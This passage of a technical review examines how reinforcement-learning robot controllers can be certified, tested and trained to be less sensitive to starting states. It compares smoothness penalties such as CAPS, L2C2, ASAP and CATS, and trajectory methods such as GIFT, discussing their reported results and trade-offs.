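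This guarantee covers where the system ends up, but the paths there can still differ a lot. While the motor is at its limit, two runs with nearby starting states receive the same push, so the gap between them grows by 20% a step. Runs starting at 4.98 and 4.99 both eventually reach zero, but at one point they are about 1.8 apart.

Finding a suitable V is difficult in higher dimensions. One approach trains a second network to represent V, then uses a verification program to check every part of the region and adds any violations to the training data. Most published results of this kind are for pendulums, cars and planar drones, with about two to six state variables. The certified region may also be much smaller than the true one, so a start outside it isn't necessarily bad.

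A chaotic walker never settles into a resting point or a repeating stride, so no Lyapunov function can prove that it converges to one. It could still be possible to prove the weaker claim that the robot always stays within a set of upright states, whatever its exact path.

### Testing what a proof assumed

Any such proof applies to a model, and the real system may behave differently. Dietrich and colleagues studied two simulated cars, where the rear car must brake in time to avoid a collision. They calculated a set of safe starts assuming the rear car could brake at 8 m/s². When they simulated a car that braked at only 3 m/s², about 0.85% of the supposedly safe starts led to a collision, mostly near the edge of the set.

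They therefore treat the calculated set as a candidate and test it in a more accurate simulator. Their method first looks for a region where failures are concentrated. It then draws a share α of the test starts from that region and the rest from the normal distribution, and corrects for the difference with importance sampling. With N tests, the failure rate is below

Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)(1 − α))

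with confidence 1 − β, where Z is the corrected failure rate in the tests and V is now the variance of the corrected results. For the cars, this limit approached the true rate faster than the limit from random testing. For a simulated drone with 12 state variables and a conventional controller, a million tests gave a limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from random testing and a true rate of about 1.37%.

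If the tests find no failures, however, random testing gives the stronger guarantee. The first two terms are then zero, but the third is about 17/N at 95% confidence and α = 0.5, compared with a limit of 3/N for N random trials without a failure.

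## Can training make a policy less sensitive, and at what cost?

Training can make the policy smoother, so that its actions change less between neighbouring states, or it can make the closed loop more stable, so that nearby trajectories stay together. Most published methods smooth the policy, because rapidly changing commands waste energy, overheat motors and wear out gears. A smoother policy doesn't always make the loop more stable, and can make it less stable.

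In the system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), making the policy less sensitive to the state can make differences in the starting state last longer. Suppose the policy is u = −kx and training penalises the squared change in the action from each step to the next. Lowering k from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the policy's Lipschitz constant from 0.5 to 0.3 and cuts the total penalty over a run by 89%. But the gap between two trajectories then takes about seven steps to halve instead of two. As k falls to 0.2, the penalty falls to zero and the gap stops shrinking. Training stops short of k = 0.2 only because it also rewards staying near zero.

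### Penalising differences between actions

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CAPS, which many later methods build on. It trains the policy to maximise

J − λ_T × |π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})| − λ_S × |π(s_t) − π(s̄)|

Here J is the ordinary training objective, π(s) is the action in state s, and s̄ is a random state drawn from a normal distribution centred on s_t. The temporal penalty, with weight λ_T, favours similar actions at consecutive steps. The spatial penalty, with weight λ_S, favours similar actions in neighbouring states, whether or not the robot visits them.

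In a simple test, the agent saw its distance from a moving goal and could close that distance in one step, so the ideal action equaled the distance. Standard agents pushed hard in one direction or the other and kept oscillating around the goal. Agents trained with CAPS took actions much closer to the ideal. On a real drone, CAPS cut power consumption by almost 80% compared with an earlier learned controller.

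Mysore and colleagues also proposed a smoothness score that later studies use. It splits a robot's actions during a run into frequencies and averages their strengths, giving more weight to high frequencies, so a lower score means smoother movement. The score measures the smoothness of those actions, not the policy's sensitivity. A robot that replayed a fixed list of slow movements would score well, although it couldn't correct any deviation.

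Kobayashi (2022) argued in *L2C2* that CAPS smooths too broadly. CAPS draws the comparison state s̄ from a normal distribution, which is unbounded, so s̄ can land far from the current state. Its temporal penalty also links all the actions along a trajectory, which pulls the policy towards a constant action. L2C2 instead draws comparison states from a box centred on the current state, with the next state at one corner. If a step changes a joint's angle by 0.02 radians and its speed by 0.5 radians per second, the comparison state differs from the current state by at most those amounts. The penalty is strongest near the centre of the box.

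*LipsNet* (Song, Duan and colleagues, 2023) changes the network instead of penalizing action differences. The network calculates the slope of its own output and rescales the output to bring the slope to a level learned in training. This level can vary from state to state, so the policy can stay steep where the task requires it. The drawback is that the robot has to calculate the slope every time it acts. A successor, *LipsNet++*, limits the slope through a penalty during training and adds a layer that filters noise from the sensor readings.

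For humanoid robots, Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, proposed a penalty on the slope of the policy's log-probabilities. They offered it as a replacement for filters and smoothness rewards, which need a lot of tuning for each robot. *DAMP* (2026), which describes a humanoid controller, uses the same penalty and writes it as the average of

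‖∇_s log π(a|s)‖²

over the states and actions in the training data. Suppose there is one state variable and one action, and the policy draws its action from a bell curve with mean μ(s) and a fixed spread σ. The penalty then averages (μ′(s)/σ)², where μ′ is the slope of the mean. With a slope of 5 and a spread of 0.5, it is 100. Halving the slope cuts it to 25, but so does doubling the spread. If the agent can adjust its own randomness, a low penalty therefore doesn't guarantee a flat policy.

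*Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) instead limits how much each layer of the network can stretch its input. It reports similar performance with less memory use during training.

### Choosing which states to compare

A random change to a walking robot's joint angles could put its foot below the floor, and a penalty that compares such states with real ones constrains the policy in states the robot can never reach. Kwak and Hwang's method, ASAP, avoids this by treating two states as neighbours if both could follow the same previous state. An extra output of the network predicts the next action from the previous state, and training pulls the actual action towards that prediction. A second penalty applies to changes in the action's rate of change, so an action that rises steadily is not penalized.

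With PPO, ASAP cut the smoothness score of Hopper, a one-legged robot, from 1.71 to 0.18, but the return fell from 2,902 to 2,691. Kwak and Hwang suspect that ASAP smoothed too much where the robot has to change its action quickly. On a two-legged walker, the score fell from 1.76 to 0.35 and the return rose from 2,654 to 3,128. The average error of a simulated arm that had to reach a target also fell, from 0.90 to 0.62 cm.

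Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, found that the original L2C2 hardly smoothed the policy at all, and identified three causes:

- The strength of the penalty depends on whichever state variable is furthest from the centre of the box. With 100 variables, that one is on average 99% of the way to the edge, so nearly every comparison gets the weakest penalty.
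- The measure of how much two action distributions differ levels off when they differ a lot, so it gives training little guidance where the policy is steepest.
- The penalty is an average over many states, so a few very steep places have little influence on it.

The new version corrects all three. In noisy tests on three simulated tasks with two training algorithms, it produced smoother actions in all six combinations of task and algorithm and better control in five. Chen and colleagues' log-probability penalty did worse in these tests and caused jitter on one task. Kobayashi and Yamanaka attribute this to the penalty acting only on the slope at a point, whereas sensor noise moves the reading some distance from that point.

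A real four-legged robot trained with the smoothing penalty walked with less joint torque and less mechanical work than one trained without it, and followed speed commands about as accurately. When the pauses between commands were removed and the sideways speed was doubled, the robot trained without the penalty fell and the other stayed up. Smoothing therefore doesn't have to make a robot worse at responding to sudden changes, although the evidence is a video demonstration, not a measured failure rate.

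### Smoothing only over time

*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) drops the spatial penalty. Its method, CATS, penalises the squared difference between consecutive actions and steadily raises the penalty's weight from zero during training.

Ahn and colleagues prove that a temporal penalty, which discourages the action from changing between one state and the next, also limits how much actions differ between neighbouring states that don't follow one another, if those states can lead to the same next state. Researchers had assumed it had no effect on such states. For example, if the actions in two states are both within 0.1 of the action in the state that follows, they are within 0.2 of each other. The proof uses the fact that the mean squared difference between two random draws is twice their variance, and the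 variance is at most the mean squared distance to any fixed point. The mean squared difference between actions in states that share a next state is therefore at most twice the temporal penalty.

This guarantee doesn't cover all shifts in the starting state equally. In a simulator without random forces, one state leads to different next states only because the agent varies its actions, so the penalty links states that differ in ways the motors can quickly produce. It may smooth the policy much less across other shifts, such as a change in the height of a humanoid's torso.

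The table gives results for policies trained with PPO. In each task, the unpenalised policy is in the first row.

| Method | Hopper return | Hopper smoothness score | Walker return | Walker smoothness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 2,658 | 1.16 | 3,510 | 1.68 |
| CAPS | 2,440 | 0.47 | 3,626 | 0.51 |
| L2C2 (original) | 2,704 | 1.50 | 3,342 | 1.74 |
| ASAP | 2,780 | 0.44 | 3,754 | 0.49 |
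| LipsNet++ | 1,878 | 0.54 | 2,344 | 0.99 |
| CATS | 3,002 | 0.22 | 4,071 | 0.41 |

The margins of error on the returns are mostly around 500 points, so the apparent gains in return are uncertain, but CATS clearly made the actions smoother. The comparison may favour CATS, because Ahn and colleagues tuned it for these tasks but took the settings for CAPS, L2C2 and ASAP from earlier work.

A fairer test compares the temporal and spatial penalties of CAPS separately, at equal smoothness. On Hopper and Walker, the two penalties gave similar returns under moderate smoothing, but the temporal penalty kept returns much higher under strong smoothing. CATS policies also had higher returns than unpenalised ones at every level of sensor noise tested. With SAC on Hopper and noise of up to half of each reading's normal variation, the CATS policy had a return of 1,846, compared with 1,114 for the unpenalised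 policy.

These tests perturb every observation. None of the smoothness studies perturbs only the starting state and then measures how far the trajectories separate, so a good result shows that the first action will change less, but not that the trajectory will change less.

### A stiff joint and a smooth policy

A policy may need to respond more strongly to the state to behave as its developers want. A humanoid's policy often outputs target angles, and a simple controller pulls each joint towards its target like a spring. Suppose the spring has a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian and someone pushes the joint 0.1 radians off its target. If the policy leaves the target where it is, the joint pushes back with 10 newton-metres. To make the joint yield more easily, the policy can move the target 0.06 radians in the direction of the push. The joint then pushes back with only 4 newton-metres,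 as if its stiffness were 40.

A policy with a Lipschitz constant of zero never moves the joint's target, so the joint stays as stiff as its spring. Tightening a single limit on the Lipschitz constant therefore can't make the robot softer than that. He and Nakamura instead limit the effective stiffness separately in each direction. In one setting, the robot's centre of mass could be 100 times stiffer vertically than horizontally.

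In simulated walking, this setting reduced the jitter of the actions by 23% and energy use by 34% compared with a policy that had no such limit, but the jitter of the joints' speeds rose by 21%. The comparison policy lacked the usual penalty on jittery actions, which makes the reduction in action jitter look larger. He and Nakamura say the robots' ability to follow commands was very similar but give no figures. On the real robot, they dropped a 2.5 kg weight tied to its hand, and the hand settled in 1.2 seconds instead of 2.4.

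They also tried a single limit for all directions. Lowering it below 2 made control unstable, as we would expect if the policy's corrections became too weak, like those of the gentle policy u = −0.1x.

### Penalising futures that diverge

Young and Pugeault try to stabilise the closed loop directly. Their first method, from 2024, modifies Dreamer V3, which learns a model whose predictions are partly random, so repeated predictions from the same state differ slightly. The method predicts three futures over 15 steps, measures how much the state and the model's internal memory vary between them at each step, and adds this variance to the policy's loss. This trains the policy to increase reward while keeping the futures close together.

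To see why this penalises instability, suppose a small random push disturbs the one-number system at every step. After 15 steps, the variance between runs is about 2 times the variance of a single push under the firm policy, u = −0.5x, and about 78 times under the gentle one. The penalty is only a stand-in for the Lyapunov exponent, because a policy can also reduce the penalty by acting less randomly or by staying in states that are easy for the model to predict.

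| Task | Exponent without penalty | Exponent with penalty | Steps for a gap of 0.0001 to reach 1, with penalty | Change in return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointmass | 0.033 | −0.028 | Never | +11 |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | 399 | −8 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.015 | 0.024 | 392 | +85 |
| Walker Stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | 141 | −11 |
| Walker Walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | 66 | +2 |
| Walker Run | 0.135 | 0.111 | 83 | +52 |
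| Cheetah Run | 0.034 | 0.028 | 325 | −63 |

Six of the seven exponents fell, but only Pointmass became stable. On Walker Walk, the penalty delayed the separation of two trajectories by nine steps, or less than a quarter of a second. On Cartpole Swingup, the exponent rose, possibly because the gap between trajectories grows too slowly to affect the penalty much. At a rate of 0.015, the gap grows by only 25% over the 15 steps that the model predicts. With only three policies per task, the rise could also be due to chance.

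When readings were noisy, the penalised policies did clearly better on four of the six tasks, including Cartpole Swingup, and about the same on the other two.

### Following one successful run

The second method, GIFT, works with any training algorithm for continuous actions. Young and Pugeault apply it to a policy that can already do its task:

1. Train a policy with the ordinary reward.
2. Run it for 1,000 steps from each of 128 starts, without random actions, and keep the run with the highest total reward as the reference trajectory.
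3. Replace the reward. At each step, find the point on the reference trajectory closest to what the robot now observes, and take the point after it as the target. The new reward is 1/((κd)² + 1), where d is the distance between the target and the robot's next observation, and κ is about 2.4.
4. Continue training the policy with the new reward alone.

The reward is 1 when the robot hits the target exactly, 0.5 at a distance of 0.42 and 0.15 at a distance of 1. It draws every trajectory towards the same path, without comparing trajectories with each other. Trajectories that follow that path closely can't be far apart, except in timing. The target depends on the robot's current position in the movement, not on the clock, so a robot that is half a stride ahead of another can stay that far ahead.

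| Task | SAC exponent | SAC return | PPO exponent | PPO return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker Walk | 0.066 → 0.005 | 976 → 974 | 0.046 → 0.053 | 961 → 904 |
| Walker Run | 0.084 → 0.011 | 759 → 735 | 0.107 → 0.064 | 656 → 635 |
| Humanoid Stand | 0.065 → 0.006 | 937 → 962 | 0.012 → 0.004 | 84 → 13 |
| Humanoid Walk | 0.192 → 0.003 | 920 → 940 | 0.012 → 0.005 | 28 → 4 |
| Humanoid Run | 0.206 → 0.004 | 282 → 346 | 0.010 → 0.006 | 12 → 8 |

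For SAC on Humanoid Walk, the exponent fell from 0.192 to 0.0034. At the lower value, a gap of 0.0001 would take about 2,700 steps to reach 1, instead of about 48. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, in which the gap would grow about 30-fold, to 0.003.

All the exponents remain positive, but over 1,000 steps we can't distinguish those below about 0.007 from zero. Zero is about the best we can expect for these robots, because a shift in their forward position persists.

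GIFT reduced the exponent about tenfold for SAC, but by a factor of about three at most for PPO. On Walker Walk, PPO's exponent rose slightly, though within the margin of error. Young and Pugeault write that the reduction is about tenfold for both algorithms, which overstates the result for PPO.

The humanoid policies trained with PPO already had low exponents before GIFT because they failed at their tasks, and GIFT made them fail more consistently. GIFT takes its reference trajectory from the policy's own best run, so if even that run ends with the robot on the floor, the new reward trains it to end up there in the same way every time. On Humanoid Stand, the exponent dropped by two-thirds and the return by 84%.

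### Is the reward to blame?

GIFT targets the suspected cause of the chaos, a reward that leaves parts of the state unconstrained. We can see how such a reward could make a policy sensitive by adding a second number, y, to the one-number system. It follows y(t+1) = 1.2y(t) + v(t), where v is a second action, and the reward depends only on x. The choices v = −0.5y and v = −0.1y then earn exactly the same return, but gaps in y shrink under the first and grow under the second. If the reward also penalises effort, the optimal choice is v = 0, which makes the agent sensitive to its starting state because gaps in y then grow by 20% a step.

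The SAC results support this explanation. Young and Pugeault kept the robot, algorithm and starting policy the same and changed only the reward. With a reward that covers everything the policy observes, the exponents fell by factors of 8 to 56. But they didn't report controls in which the policy trained for equally long on its original reward or on a reward that follows only part of the reference trajectory. Without these controls, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from covering every dimension and how much from extra training or from having a single path to follow.

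A reward that constrains every dimension isn't enough on its own, since PPO policies trained with this kind of reward stayed clearly chaotic on Walker Walk and Walker Run. It isn't always necessary either, because friction can also make trajectories converge, although Young and Pugeault write that they converge only if the reward constrains every dimension. If y followed y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + v(t), gaps in y would halve at every step without any correction from the policy.

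If the explanation is right for walking robots, developers could reduce sensitivity by adding a few terms to the reward, such as one for how the arms swing. This would be worthwhile only if the irregular movement does harm, since controlling it takes effort.

### Lost return and slower reactions

Mild smoothing often costs nothing and may even help, as the tables above show, perhaps because a standard policy jitters more than its task requires. Strong smoothing does cost return. With SAC on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Ahn and colleagues compared three ways of applying the same kind of penalty:

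| Penalty on Ant | Return | Smoothness score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3,656 | 2.29 |
| Half strength throughout | 3,129 | 0.53 |
| Full strength throughout | 2,572 | 0.29 |
| Rising from zero to full strength | 4,251 | 0.56 |

Applying the full penalty from the beginning lowered the return by 30%. Raising it gradually avoided this loss but made the actions somewhat less smooth. Ahn and colleagues suggest that an agent under a strong penalty can't try the abrupt actions it needs to discover good behaviour. Part of the loss in return from smoothing would then come from the penalty disrupting learning, rather than from the smoothness of the final policy.

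Some loss of return is unavoidable if the task rewards speed. When Kobayashi and Yamanaka strengthened their penalty on Ant, the robot moved more smoothly but more slowly. Mysore and colleagues also found that CAPS agents took longer to reach their goals on two tasks. With SAC on the pendulum task, for example, the return fell from −140 to −166.

Abrupt switches don't always save much time, however. The block on a frictionless track can travel one metre in 2 seconds at best, by switching from full acceleration to full braking halfway. If the controller acts every 10 milliseconds and spreads the switch over a tenth of a second, the temporal penalty for the switch falls by 90% and the trip takes about one millisecond longer.

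These methods also make training longer. In a test on Walker, CATS added 20% to the training time and the other smoothness methods added between 29% and 84%. GIFT needs a second phase of training.

### Jumps that the task needs

Smoothing a policy's abrupt switch between two actions matters much more when the actions in between are dangerous. In the simple model of a car approaching an obstacle, reducing the steepness of the steering policy from 5 to 2 made collisions nearly 400 times as common, though they still occurred from less than 0.5% of starts. The average return would barely change, so training with a smoothness penalty could easily favour the flatter policy.

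Kobayashi recognises that the Lipschitz constant should be large wherever a small change in state requires an abrupt change in action. Setting the right constant for every region by hand is impossible, so L2C2 relies on the ordinary training loss to outweigh the penalty in those regions. This works if the agent often experiences the consequences of smoothing over the abrupt change. It works less well for the car, because very few training runs start close enough to the centre line to crash.

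A temporal penalty has the advantage of allowing an abrupt switch between neighbouring starts. A car that has started to pass on the left keeps steering left, so its consecutive actions are similar even if a car starting a centimetre away steers right. A spatial penalty compares the actions on the two sides and so discourages the switch. Even with a temporal penalty, random actions during training can still blur the switch somewhat by carrying cars from both sides to the same place. A temporal penalty also discourages switches during a run, such as the block's change from accelerating to braking.

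GIFT raises a different problem because its single reference trajectory passes the obstacle on only one side. A car that starts on the other side would earn more of the new reward by crossing over. A robot that must walk in whatever direction a person commands would presumably need a separate reference for each kind of command. Even in plain walking, the method rewards one gait, although others might suit other starts better. Young and Pugeault didn't measure how much variety the policies lost, but they warn that a robot may converge poorly if it starts far from the reference run's starting state. They also note that the best run may pass through states that are hard to stabilise.

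### Training from more varied starts

Varying the starting state during training is simpler than any of these methods and addresses a different weakness. It lets the agent practice in states it would otherwise never visit. This helped walkers withstand pushes in the tests by Rajeswaran and colleagues, and it made humanoids much better at taking over from other agents in the relay experiment. A smoothness penalty does not provide this practice, because it only makes the policy respond to a new state much as it responds to nearby states.

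Training from varied starts doesn't reward a policy for making trajectories converge. If a humanoid walks well from two neighbouring starts, it earns the full return from both, even if the strides in the two walks soon become unrelated. Young and Pugeault already began each training episode from a random draw from the task's distribution of starts, and their walkers and cheetahs were still chaotic. A wider distribution might make them less chaotic indirectly, by teaching the robot stronger corrections, but there is no direct evidence that it does.

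If the robot only has to avoid falling, training from varied starts is better supported by the evidence and doesn't force the robot into a single gait. If its exact movements have to be repeatable, for example because it works next to another machine, the fine-tuned SAC policies are the strongest result so far, although only in simulation. The two approaches could be combined by fine-tuning a policy that was first trained from many starts. To compare them, researchers would have to train the same robot with narrow starts, wide starts and GIFT, then measure both its exponent and how often it falls.
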